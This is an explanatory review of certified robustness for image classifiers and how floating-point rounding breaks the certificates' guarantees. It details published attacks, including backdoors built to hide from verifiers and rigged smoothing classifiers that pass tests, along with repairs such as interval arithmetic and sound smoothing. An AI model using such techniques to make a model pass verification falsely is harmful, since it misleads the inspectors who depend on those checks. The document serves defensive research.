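# When provable defenses fail because their assumptions do not match real attackers

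## What does a robustness certificate promise, and what does it assume?

A provable defense is a method of building or checking a machine learning system that gives a mathematical guarantee about how the system will behave under attack. Most of the work concerns classifiers, programs that sort inputs such as photographs into a fixed list of classes. For a classifier, the guarantee is usually a certificate, a proof that the output for one particular input stays the same under every change in a stated set.

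Every such proof depends on assumptions about the arithmetic, the software, the attacker and the data. Researchers have repeatedly defeated certified systems by violating one of these assumptions, even though the proof was valid. Proposals to guarantee the safety of far more capable AI systems rely on similar assumptions.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often invisibly to a person, so that a model gets it wrong. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the systematic study of such inputs to two groups. Biggio and colleagues showed in 2013 that malicious alterations could help inputs evade several kinds of learned classifier, and Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example". These inputs take little computation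 to find but rarely turn up by chance, so a classifier can handle thousands of random distortions in ordinary testing and still fail on one that an attacker picks.

Many early defenses resisted only the attacks known at the time, and stronger attacks later broke them. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes certificates as an attempt to escape that cycle. To offer a certificate, a defender has to commit to a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, can change and wants. In the usual threat model, set out formally in *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), the attacker knows the network's architecture and all its parameters, wants any wrong answer, and can replace the input x only with an x′ within a distance ε of it.

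All the points within that distance form a norm ball, whose shape depends on how distance is measured. The ℓ₂ norm is ordinary straight-line distance. The ℓ∞ norm counts only the largest change to any coordinate (for an image, a pixel value), and the ℓ₁ norm adds up the sizes of all the changes. In two dimensions, the three balls are a disc, a square and a diamond. Cohen and colleagues calculate that, when pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ₂ distance of 1.0 allows one pixel to change by all 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels to change by 8 levels each.

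### Certificates, soundness and completeness

A certificate for a classifier f at an input x is a proof that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ R. R is the certified radius, and the ball of altered inputs is the certified set. Because the proof covers every point in the ball, no attack that stays within it can change the prediction, even if the attack is new or the attacker has studied the defense.

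The easiest case to work by hand is a two-class linear classifier, which computes the score w·x + b and picks a class by its sign. The decision boundary is where the score is zero, and its distance from x is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. Suppose w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (2, 1). The score is 3·2 + 4·1 − 5 = 5 and the length of w is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the certified radius is 5/5 = 1. The nearest boundary point is (1.4, 0.2), one unit away. A slightly longer step in the same direction, to (1.34, 0.12), gives a score of −0.5 and changes the class, so 1 is the largest radius that can be certified here. The radius also depends on the norm used to measure changes to x. For ℓ∞, the divisor is |3| + |4| = 7, and the radius drops to about 0.71.

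A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property of a network for every input in a set. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) classifies verifiers by soundness and completeness. A sound verifier never declares a false property proved, and a complete one can prove every true property, given enough time. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound but proves nothing, while one that searches for adversarial examples and answers "robust" whenever it finds none is complete but unsound. The linear formula above is both sound and complete. Most methods that work on large networks are sound but incomplete, so a missing certificate is not evidence that an attack exists.

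### Four ways to obtain a certificate

A neural network has no simple formula for the distance to its decision boundary, but it gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest. The quantity to control is therefore the margin, the winning class's score minus a rival's. If the smallest margin anywhere in the ball is positive for every rival, the label cannot change there. The four main methods differ in how they find or bound that minimum.

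Exact solvers find the minimum itself. Most of the networks they handle use ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Each unit is therefore in one of two states, and once the solver fixes every unit's state, the network is linear and the minimum is easy to compute. The solver encodes the units as either-or constraints and searches the combinations of states, ruling out many at once where it can. This method is sound and complete in exact arithmetic, but the problem is NP-complete, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Li and colleagues estimated that the practical limit at the time of their survey was about 100,000 neurons for networks trained to be easy to verify and about 10,000 for others.

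Bound propagation puts limits on the minimum instead of computing it exactly. It carries upper and lower limits on values through the network layer by layer. Suppose a unit computes 2a − b, where a and b are each between 0 and 1. The result is between −1 and 2, and after a ReLU it is between 0 and 2. Those limits feed the next layer, and the process repeats up to the margins. The method is sound because the true values always stay within the limits, but the limits can be loose. If a and b were always equal, 2a − b would stay between 0 and 1, but plain intervals don't capture that relationship. Tighter versions replace the intervals with linear functions, which preserve some of the dependence between units. Even so, Li and colleagues found that the looseness compounds with depth, and that beyond about ten layers these methods certified nothing useful.

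The strongest current tools combine exact search with bound propagation. One of them, α,β-CROWN, won the annual contest among verifiers that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. It propagates linear bounds, splits the problem in two when the bounds are too loose to settle it, and repeats. The contest's networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, and most of the benchmarks used networks with fewer than ten million.

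A Lipschitz bound replaces the search with a single number. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance d never moves the output by more than L·d. Given such a constant for each margin, the only check needed is margin > L·ε, as Murray (2026) writes it in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, and the certified radius is the margin divided by L. For a linear classifier, L = ‖w‖. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound on L, but for an ordinarily trained network that product is usually so large that the certified radius is close to zero. Researchers therefore build networks from layers whose constant is at most 1 and train them to have wide margins.

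Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers around one image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The standard network started with a margin of 10.2 but lost all of it within a distance of about 0.07, whereas the Lipschitz-bounded network had a certified radius of about 0.24, so a large margin alone does not indicate robustness. For years, Lipschitz bounding worked only on small networks, until *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled it to between one and two billion parameters on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. It remains a problem for language models because the standard attention mechanism they rely on has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer, the architecture built on attention, with certificates at comparable radii.

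Randomized smoothing can be applied to any network architecture. The defender adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, runs the network on each copy and takes the majority answer. A small change to the input barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can barely change the vote shares. This method made certificates feasible on ImageNet years before Lipschitz networks reached billions of parameters. On a sample of 500 test images, Cohen and colleagues got correct, certified answers for 49% at an ℓ₂ radius of 0.5 and for 12% at a radius of 3.0. The certificate applies only to the majority vote, and the underlying network may be as fragile as before. The certificate is also probabilistic, since nobody can compute the vote shares exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimated them from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per image, and accepted a 0.1%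 chance of certifying too large a radius.

### A smoothing radius, worked out

Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the top class, pB the probability for the runner-up, and σ the standard deviation of the noise. Cohen and colleagues proved that the vote cannot change within the radius

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two positions are about 1.28 and −1.28, and R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

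With two classes, the formula follows from the worst case. Of all the networks that would produce a 90% vote, the one an attacker could flip with the smallest shift in a given direction is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to that direction. For 90% of the noisy copies to fall on the correct side, the input must be 1.28 standard deviations from the boundary, which is 0.64 when σ = 0.5. A shift of 0.64 puts the input on the boundary, and the vote falls to 50%. Flipping any other network with the same vote takes a shift at least as large. The formula also gives the correct radius for the earlier linear classifier, whose input was one unit from the boundary. With σ = 0.5, about 97.7% of the noisy copies fall on the correct side, which corresponds to two standard deviations and a radius of 0.5 × 2 = 1.

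The number of samples limits how large a radius can be certified. Cohen and colleagues calculate that certifying a radius of 4σ at 99.9% confidence takes roughly 100,000 noisy copies of the input, even if every copy gets the same label.

### Floating-point numbers and rounding

These formulas use real numbers, but deployed networks almost always use floating-point numbers. A floating-point number is a form of scientific notation with a fixed number of binary digits, divided among a sign, a significand that holds the number's digits, and an exponent that places the point. The common single-precision format holds 24 significant binary digits. The number 2²⁴ + 1 (16,777,217) needs 25, so the computer rounds it to 2²⁴ (16,777,216).

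Szász and colleagues show how a small rounding error can erase a whole result. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision, which has more digits. Order matters too, because subtracting before adding the 1 gives the right answer even in single precision. A neural network's score is a long chain of such sums, and parallel hardware may add the terms in a different order from one run to the next.

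Murray points out that rounding occurs both when the network runs and when the certifier calculates margins, constants and radii. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) found that the proofs behind several prominent methods implicitly assume exact real numbers, and that an attacker can exploit the rounding errors this ignores. Rounding also complicates the judging of verifiers. When a supposed counterexample lies extremely close to the decision boundary, whether it counts can depend on the software that evaluates it. To address this, Ladner and colleagues use one fixed software version for the contest, but they concede that no ruling on such cases is independent of the implementation.

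### The guarantee as a conditional statement

Written out in full, the security guarantee that people want from a certificate looks like this:

A robustness certificate guarantees that no attack can turn a correct answer into a wrong one if several assumptions hold. The deployed system must be the one analyzed in the proof, and rounding must never change its answers. The attacker must stay inside the certified set, and the true label must be the same throughout that set. The training data, the weights and the random noise must be free of tampering.

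The theorem proves only that the mathematical function f does not change its output within the ball. For this to provide security, the other conditions must also hold.

Faithful deployment is a stronger condition than it may look, because changing the number format or the order of operations produces a different function from the one in the proof. Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the idealized network, from practical soundness, which concerns the network as it runs on real hardware, and prove that the first does not imply the second.

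The certified set also has to contain the changes that attackers make. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) observe in *Position* that threat models built on norm balls are unlikely to cover rotating or shifting an image. A certificate in one norm can also fail to rule out attacks that are small in another.

A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct, so a certified prediction that is wrong at x stays wrong throughout the ball. Cullen and colleagues give the extreme example of a classifier that gives the same answer for every input and is therefore certified everywhere. An input that is already an adversarial example can also be certified. Researchers partly correct for this by reporting certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that are both certified and correctly classified, but this requires the true labels, which a deployed system does not have.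 Stability also stops being meaningful if the ball is too large. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an ℓ∞ change of 0.5 can turn any picture into uniform gray, so a classifier that is stable over that ball must give the gray image the same label as the original picture.

Finally, a certificate takes the weights as given. Someone who plants a backdoor (a hidden behavior set off by a chosen trigger) shapes the network before any proof begins, and Murray shows that controlling the weights is enough to obtain false certificates. Smoothing also depends on randomness, since its radius formula holds only for noise from the stated distribution.

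### Three kinds of failure

A successful attack on a certified system can mean that the theorem is false, that the implementation violates the theorem, or that the theorem holds but does not provide the security people expected. Each problem needs a different repair, so it is important to identify which one occurred.

The theorem is false if all its premises hold and some input inside the certified set still changes the output in exact arithmetic. In the linear example, forgetting to divide by ‖w‖ would give a certified radius of 5 when the true radius is 1. Correcting this kind of error requires new mathematics or a weaker claim.

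A certificate can be wrong even when the theorem is right, because the software may not compute what the theorem describes. Suppose the program underestimates ‖w‖ as 4. It then reports a radius of 1.25, but the point (1.34, 0.12), at distance 1.1, is classified differently. Something similar has happened in practice. Brau and colleagues recount how Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in the reference implementation of GloRo, a Lipschitz-based method. In one demonstration, a model received certificates at radius 1.58 for 98.42% of a standard test set of handwritten digits, but attacks within that radius found more adversarial examples than that figure allows. Brau and colleagues also worry more broadly about the power method, a common way to compute a layer's Lipschitz constant. It approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early inflates the radius.

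This kind of failure can occur even when the certifier makes no mistake, because the deployed network rounds differently from its idealized version. Murray found counterexamples to a certifier that computes in exact arithmetic and whose code other researchers had formally verified. Engineers can fix such failures with better code or with a proof that accounts for the deployed network's arithmetic.

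In the remaining case, the mathematics is right and the software implements it faithfully, but the attacker still succeeds, perhaps by rotating the image or because the model's answer was already wrong. Cullen and colleagues argue that such cases risk turning certificates into "security theater", because a guarantee sounds absolute and its users may neglect other safeguards. They grant that a partial guarantee is better than none, but expect the false confidence to outweigh the gain. It is hard to dispute their point that a certificate doesn't show whether someone has already attacked the input. Whether users are in fact misled is an empirical question, and they don't measure it.

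## How can rounding errors defeat a correct proof?

A certifier that rounds its calculations can report a radius slightly larger than the true one. The proof behind the radius formula is still valid, but the classifier can assign a different class to an input that lies between the two radii.

A hand calculation shows how rounding can make a certified radius too large. Take a linear classifier with w = (1, 1), b = 0 and x = (1, 0), and a certifier that keeps only three significant digits. The score is 1 and the length of w is √2, so the true radius is 1/√2, or about 0.7071. The certifier stores √2 as 1.41, divides 1 by it and reports 0.709. A step of 0.708 straight toward the boundary stays inside the reported radius but changes the class. With single precision (about seven decimal digits) or double precision (about sixteen), the gap still exists but is normally far smaller.

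Exact solvers have a similar weakness. Nearly all the optimization programs they rely on calculate in floating point and tolerate small errors to run faster, according to *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025), the release paper for one of them. If an error makes a possible label change look impossible, the certificate is false.

How easily an attacker can exploit rounding errors depends on how closely the verifier's certified region approaches the decision boundary. A complete verifier certifies right up to the boundary, so any error in the wrong direction can produce a false certificate. An incomplete verifier stops short of it, which leaves an accidental safety margin. Four groups of researchers have obtained false certificates from rounding, under very different assumptions about what the attacker controls.

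### Images at the edge of robustness

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier. MIPVerify turns the robustness question into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and passes it to the commercial solver Gurobi. In the paper's main scenario, the network is fixed and the attacker chooses only the inputs.

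Jia and Rinard trained one small network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and another on CIFAR-10. Both networks had convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image. PyTorch, the software that ran the networks, can compute these layers in several ways that agree in exact arithmetic but round differently, so they tested five of them, two on ordinary processors and three on graphics processors.

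An ordinary test image is usually too far from the boundary between robust and non-robust for rounding errors to matter. Jia and Rinard therefore dimmed each image until MIPVerify barely certified it. They then looked for the point in the certified ball with the smallest margin and tried tiny random changes to it. They required every altered image to lie within the stated distance in both single and double precision, so that an error in measuring the distance could not explain a success.

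The attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, which covered 32 images from each collection on each of five implementations. It succeeded in half of its 64 attempts against Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors than the others. Against each of the other four methods, between 8 and 18 attempts succeeded. In 18 cases, the running network already misclassified the smallest-margin point before any random search. Some attempts failed because the solver ran out of time, so an attacker who gave it more time might do better.

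CROWN, an incomplete verifier based on bound propagation, was harder to defeat. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones, all of which MIPVerify had certified. To get a false certificate from CROWN, Jia and Rinard had to assume an attacker who also supplies the network. They built a network with a unit that CROWN proved could never switch on, but that rounding sometimes switched on when the network ran. This happened because CROWN merges the weights of several layers before calculating its bounds, while the running network applies the layers one at a time. They found adversarial examples for all five implementations. The scores were only about 10⁻⁷, but Jia and Rinard note that an attacker could rescale them to look normal.

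### A network built to mislead the solver

An attacker who designs the network can cause much larger errors. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) again targeted MIPVerify, this time breaking its assumption that the order of additions makes no difference. A computer can lose a small number by adding it to a huge one before the huge one cancels, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ can come out as 0 instead of 1. Zombori and colleagues built a tiny network around a unit that exploits this. The running network adds the small number last and keeps it, but the solver rearranges the calculation in ways that its users do not control, and loses it. The unit therefore acts as a switch that is on in the running network and off in the solver's version.

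Zombori and colleagues tested 8,500 settings of this network with three solvers, Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK. For every setting, the label could change somewhere in the input range, but all three solvers reported that it could not. Anyone who inspected the network would notice the huge weights, so they also spread them over 20 or 50 layers of moderate weights. The solvers still gave the wrong answer in nearly all cases.

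They then used the switch to hide a backdoor in an existing MNIST classifier. The backdoor shifted the predicted digit by one whenever the top-left pixel was brighter than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. That pixel is 0 in every MNIST image, so every image is within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 of one that triggers the backdoor, and the true error rate under attack at that distance was 100%. MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as for the clean network.

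Two simple, standard attack programs, which search for adversarial examples without proving anything, did better than the proof. They found adversarial examples created by the backdoor, one with a success rate above 30% and the other above 90%. When Zombori and colleagues replaced the single pixel with a pattern of several, both rates fell below 3%, the same as for the clean network.

They also ran preliminary tests on other verifiers, using the public code without tuning. Neurify wrongly certified all 1,000 test images on the backdoored network, although a fault in its code may have contributed. Another verifier, nnenum, wrongly certified 180 of 980 images and was inconclusive on the rest. RefinePoly, which combines an exact solver with bound propagation designed to be sound in floating point, wrongly certified 33 of 980. ReluVal, which uses interval arithmetic, did not wrongly certify the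 small network, but its code could not process the backdoored one.

### Unmodified models and ordinary images

Jin and colleagues tested whether rounding could defeat certificates for models and images that nobody had prepared for the attack. Their attacker knows the classifier's parameters and can use the certifier to compute the radius at any input. The attack moves the input toward the decision boundary by slightly less than the reported radius, then tries neighboring floating-point numbers, which differ only in their last digits.

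Measuring how far the input has moved also involves rounding, so Jin and colleagues used two threat models. In the weak model, an attack succeeds if the distance calculated by ordinary software is no greater than the reported radius. The strong model uses an upper bound on the true distance instead, so the altered input in a successful attack is certain to be inside the reported radius. Only a success in the strong model proves that the radius was too large, because in the weak model the radius might be correct and the calculated distance slightly too small.

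For linear classifiers the radius formula is exact, so the attack should never succeed. On random linear classifiers, 10,000 for each number of input dimensions, it succeeded over 50% of the time under the weak threat model and around 5% under the strong one. Under the weak model, the success rate rose with the number of dimensions, then levelled off at about half. Jin and colleagues suggest this is because rounding is effectively random, so it inflates the radius about half the time and shrinks it the other half.

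They also trained 45 linear classifiers on MNIST, one for each pair of digits. In the weak model they broke certificates on 44 classifiers, with a success rate of up to 23.24%. In the strong model they broke certificates on only 11, with a success rate of up to 0.16%. One image, with pixel values from 0 to 255, had a reported radius of 333.6087764918925, but an altered version at a distance of 333.6087764918924 was classified differently.

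For neural networks, Jin and colleagues used only the weak model and worked in the opposite order. They first found an altered image that changed the class, then ran a verifier on the original image with the radius set to the exact distance between the two. A Gurobi-based verifier wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 images, or 15.83%, on an ordinarily trained MNIST network with 100 hidden units. On a network trained so that all its ReLU units stayed active, the rate was 60.76%. β-CROWN, a forerunner of the α,β-CROWN verifier, wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 images, or 2.6%, on a network with a single hidden unit. These rates are for radii chosen to lie exactly on the boundary, and a user who picks a round number such as 0.1 would rarely land so close to it.

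### Why subtracting a small margin is not sound

Subtracting a small constant from every radius could cover errors in the thirteenth decimal place, but Jin and colleagues point out that no constant is safe for all models, because the error depends on the number of input features, the number of operations and the size of the numbers. They constructed a linear classifier whose radius was wrong by as much as 1,000, and they report that attacks can still succeed after subtracting 0.1.

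The error of 1,000 in that example is tiny relative to the radius, which is above 10¹⁶ because the weights and inputs are so extreme. Shrinking every radius by a small percentage would correct that error, but it doesn't work when large terms nearly cancel, because the relative error then has no fixed limit. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 3 − 2²⁴ comes to 4 instead of 3, so a radius proportional to that score would be a third too large.

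Jia and Rinard reject the same shortcut for exact solvers, which would be to verify a network at a distance of 0.1 and claim robustness only at 0.09999. They argue that nobody has proved how large the solver's error can be, and that an attacker who controls the network can enlarge it. The amount subtracted has to come from an analysis of the actual calculation.

### False certificates from randomized smoothing

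Randomized smoothing never analyzes the network's internal arithmetic, but it does add noise to the input. Voráček and Hein (2022) showed in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* that rounding in that addition alone can invalidate the certificate.

The smoothing theorem relies on noisy copies of two nearby inputs looking much alike. With real numbers, any noisy value could have come from either input, but floating-point rounding leaves gaps, so some values could have come from only one. In an 8-bit format that Voráček and Hein use as an example, adding a number to 6.5 can give 2 or 2.25 but never 2.125, even though the format can represent 2.125. The last digits of a noisy value therefore carry information about the original value.

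Voráček and Hein built a classifier that uses this information to check whether its input, a single number, could be a noisy copy of 210/255 (about 0.82). Noisy copies of 210/255 practically always pass, while only about 46% of noisy copies of 0 do. With noise of σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies, smoothing certified a radius of 1.26 around 210/255. However, the smoothed classifier gives the opposite answer at 0, which is about 0.8 away and so inside that radius. A tighter standard method of estimating the vote would have certified a radius of 1.9.

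The problem gets worse in high dimensions, because every pixel leaks a little information. Voráček and Hein consider a typical CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, and a second image that differs from it by at most 2/255 in each. They calculate that a noisy copy of one image has at most about a 2 in 10 million chance of also being a possible noisy copy of the other. A sample of 100,000 copies will therefore probably contain none that the two images share, so the vote at one image reveals almost nothing about the vote at the other.

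They exploited this on CIFAR-10, with its ten classes merged into two. Their classifier received certificates at an ℓ₂ radius of 3 for all of the first 1,000 test images, but each had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. The classifier can be built from standard linear and ReLU layers, though the construction probably fails if some calculations use single precision and others double.

### The disputed smoothing attack

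Jin and colleagues had also reported a successful attack on smoothing, against an ordinary MNIST network that they had not designed for the attack. Their highest success rate was 21.11%, at a noise level of σ = 7 with 100 noisy copies per vote. Voráček and Hein examined an early version of that work and could not reproduce the result.

They suspect that the apparent successes were due to chance. Certification allows for sampling error by using a statistical bound on the vote, but Jin and colleagues appear to have accepted a simple majority as proof that the altered image had changed class. The attack also tried many altered versions of each image, which made a chance success more likely.

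Suppose the correct class would get 60% of the vote at some altered image. In a sample of 100 noisy copies, it would still get less than half the votes about 1.7% of the time. Jin and colleagues tried 1,000 neighboring alterations per image, so at that rate about 17 would appear to succeed even though the smoothed classifier had not changed its answer.

The published numbers fit this explanation. When Jin and colleagues raised the number of noisy copies from 100 to 10,000, the attack's success rate fell from 21.11% to 4.79% at σ = 7 and from 0.24% to 0.05% at σ = 1. More copies make the vote less random but don't make the arithmetic more precise. Jin and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not study how their success rate relates to smoothing's built-in failure probability. This dispute does not affect their results on linear classifiers, which involve no sampling. Voráček and Hein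 add that if the attack did work, it would only strengthen the case for a repair.

### How realistic are these attackers?

Jin and colleagues assume the least, since their attacker only needs to know the model and have an ordinary image. But the attacker gains very little, because someone who can alter an image by 333.6087764918924 can almost certainly alter it by a trillionth more, and a linear classifier fails just past its true radius even without rounding errors. The result disproves the guarantee as stated, which matters to anyone who relies on it as a theorem, but it hardly changes the danger to a deployed system. Jia and Rinard's main scenario assumes somewhat more, because the attacker must also get the system to rely on a certificate for a specially dimmed image.

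Zombori and colleagues, like Voráček and Hein, assume an attacker who supplies the whole model. Both groups had in mind a developer seeking approval for a product, who has this much control. Voráček and Hein compare the situation to the diesel scandal, in which carmakers' software detected emissions tests. A company could use an ordinary network for most inputs and switch to the rigged classifier near known test images. An inspector could counter this by testing on images the company has never seen, but that would not help against Zombori and colleagues' backdoor, which works on every digit.

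Murray measured the effect of controlling a network's weights, using a certifier that calculates exactly, so only the running network made rounding errors. On three normally trained image classifiers, a search at the usual radii found no false certificate for any test image. False certificates existed only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. Murray then altered each network by adding large constants that cancel out in exact arithmetic, which lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. The same search now found false certificates at the usual radii for 24 test images on MNIST, 204 on Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9% of the certified images).

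So rounding is a minor threat when the model comes from someone trustworthy, but it becomes serious if the supplier wants the model to pass verification. All of these attacks are laboratory demonstrations, and in 2022 Jin and colleagues knew of no certified defense in deployment.

### Interval arithmetic and its cost

The standard fix is to round in the safe direction. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit, and after every operation the computer rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up. The three-digit certifier would then place √2 between 1.41 and 1.42 and the radius between 0.704 and 0.710. It would report 0.704, which is below the true radius of 0.7071.

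Jin and colleagues proved that if a method is sound with real numbers, and every operation in it has an interval version, then the lower limit of the resulting radius is sound in floating point. When they used interval arithmetic on random linear classifiers, their attack's success rate fell to 0% in both threat models. They left applying it to other verifiers for future work.

A verifier has to round properly at every step. Zombori and colleagues failed to mislead ReluVal, an interval-based verifier, but it widens its intervals by a fixed constant instead of by the actual rounding error. They expect that an attack designed for ReluVal could succeed.

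Interval arithmetic loses almost nothing on a single formula, but in deep networks the limits widen at each layer, and the loss can be severe. Murray measured this loss for GPUPoly, a bound-propagation verifier that accounts for rounding both in its own calculations and in the network's. Accounting for rounding lost no certificates in double precision, but in single precision it reduced certified robust accuracy on MNIST from 97.09% to 90.46%, and on four harder image tasks from between 41% and 75% to 0.02% or less. GPUPoly adds an allowance for rounding to every multiplication, and those allowances compound through the network.

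Murray's method is less wasteful. It keeps the Lipschitz bound for the exact network and subtracts from the margin a single limit on how far rounding can move the scores. In its most precise mode, it kept at least 98.3% of its certified robust accuracy on four of the five image tasks and 76.6% on CIFAR-10, where that accuracy fell from 35.95% to 27.52%. It took 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop. At half precision, which keeps only about three decimal digits, neither method certified anything. Murray's certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks, a simpler design than most image classifiers use.

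A certifier could avoid rounding by using exact fractions, but these grow longer with every operation. Calculating the Lipschitz constant this way took tens of hours for the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network. Murray did most of the calculation in double precision, added a proven limit on the rounding error, and obtained nearly identical constants for the whole network in 19.5 seconds.

### Sound smoothing on quantized inputs

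Interval arithmetic is hard to apply to smoothing, because the certifier would have to show that rounding could not change the network's answer on any noisy copy. Voráček and Hein note that the available Lipschitz bounds for the deep networks people normally smooth range from about 10³⁰ to 10¹³⁰, which is far too loose to rule out such a change even for errors of 10⁻⁸.

The repair relies on digital images being quantized, meaning that each pixel value is one of 256 levels. It rounds every noisy copy to a similar grid before the network sees it, which removes the revealing last digits. It also replaces floating-point noise by calculating the probability of each grid level in advance, to high precision, and then picking levels at random using whole numbers. The only remaining assumption is a source of fair coin flips.

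With this method, the rigged one-number classifier gets a certified radius of about 0.6, which no longer reaches the point that disproved the original certificate. Ordinary networks lose almost no certified accuracy. For one group of CIFAR-10 networks, the share of images with correct certified answers stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the standard method's at every radius tested. This suggests that the results of normally trained networks did not depend on the flaw.

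The running time depends on whether the certifier reuses its noise. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 9.82 seconds with the standard method, 9.87 seconds with the sound method when all images shared one set of noise, and 31.70 seconds with fresh noise for each image. For ImageNet, the times were 8.65, 8.67 and 129 seconds. Sharing noise keeps each certificate valid, but an unlucky sample can then affect many images.

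If an input is not quantized, the certifier can first round it to a grid and subtract the distance moved from the certified radius. For an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image and a grid spacing of 1/1000, this reduces the radius by at most about 0.028.

### Repairing the solvers

To defend against their own attack, Zombori and colleagues propose adding tiny random changes to the weights before verification, which takes little computation. Changes of one part in a billion did not affect the MNIST classifier's accuracy, but they disrupted the exact cancellation that the switch depends on. About half the time, the switch then stays off permanently, which disables the backdoor. Otherwise the backdoor still works, but the solver can now detect it. In one such case, MIPVerify detected the backdoor for 98.3% of the test images. Either outcome is acceptable if the inspector approves only the altered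 network. Zombori and colleagues don't claim that this defense stops other numerical attacks, and they expect that others exist.

A more general repair is a solver whose own arithmetic is sound. When Jia and Rinard wrote in 2020, exact solvers existed but were slow, and nobody had applied them to neural networks. SCIP 10.0, released in 2025, is the first version of the SCIP solver with an exact mode for mixed-integer linear programs. This mode computes mostly in floating point with safe rounding directions, uses exact arithmetic where necessary, and records the steps that support its answer. It supports only some of SCIP's usual techniques. It is also unclear how well exact solving would work on neural networks. *Certified Constraint Propagation and Dual Proof Analysis* (2024) compares exact and floating-point versions of SCIP on a general library of optimization problems, excluding any that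 the floating-point version could not solve within two hours.

Jia and Rinard point out that an exact solver is not enough, because the verifier must also translate the network into an optimization problem exactly, and the result holds only for a network that runs in exact arithmetic. They knew of no deep learning library that offers exact arithmetic. They suggest restricting weights and activations to coarse grids, so that the running network can round away its errors and match the verified one exactly. This has worked for binarized networks, an extreme case of coarse values, but researchers know much less about how to train and verify robust networks of this kind than about ordinary ones.

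## Is the network that was verified the network that runs?

Even a verifier that calculates exactly can issue false certificates, because its proof is about an idealized network, while the deployed network is a floating-point program. The idealized network's output depends only on the input and the weights. Szász and colleagues treat the deployed network's output as also depending on its environment, which includes the number format, hardware, software library and order in which the computer adds numbers.

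Because that order can vary between runs, Szász and colleagues define the deployed network's output as the set of all scores with a nonzero chance of occurring. A verifier is practically sound only if its proof covers every score in that set for every input in the ball.

### Why the order of additions matters

Double precision has 53 significant binary digits, so it avoids the earlier problem at 2²⁴, but the same problem occurs at 2⁵³. Adding 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0, while reordering the sum as 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

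A verifier that uses exact arithmetic would calculate this sum as 1 in any order, which is correct for the idealized network but wrong for a computer that adds from left to right. Exact arithmetic therefore removes the verifier's own rounding errors, but the verified network still differs from the deployed one unless the deployed network also calculates exactly.

Interval arithmetic does better, but only if the verifier knows the order in which the computer adds. Szász and colleagues prove that the interval always contains the exact value, and also the value a computer gets by adding in the same order and format as the verifier. If the computer may use a different order, the second guarantee fails. Suppose the verifier calculates (1 + 1) + 2⁵³. Every step is exact, so its interval is the single number 2⁵³ + 2. A computer that starts with 2⁵³ and adds the ones separately loses both to rounding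 and gets 2⁵³, which is outside the interval. Szász and colleagues prove that if the environment allows every order, then under any standard rounding rule, some sum added in some order will fall outside its interval. More refined kinds of bound propagation fail too, because for a plain sum of constants they reduce to interval arithmetic or something very close to it.

The verifier could still get a safe lower limit by finding the order of addition that gives the lowest result. Trying every order is impractical, since there are more than 34 million ways to add ten numbers in pairs, and a unit in a neural network often adds hundreds. Sorting the numbers doesn't work either, because adding the largest first doesn't always give the lowest result. If a computer starts with 2⁵³ and adds 1.25 three times, each addition rounds up and the total is 2⁵³ + 6, but if it adds the small numbers first, the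 total is 2⁵³ + 4. Szász and colleagues have similar counterexamples for other rounding rules. They suspect that finding the order with the lowest result is NP-hard, as other researchers have proved for a closely related problem.

### Networks that respond to their environment

Szász and colleagues tested whether existing verifiers would miss such differences in practice by planting some. They took a small MNIST classifier trained to be robust at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 and made five versions, each with a backdoor that responds to the environment instead of the image. Two of the backdoors respond to the number format and three to the order of additions. An active backdoor changes the answer on nearly every image, lowering accuracy from 98.11% to 0.11%.

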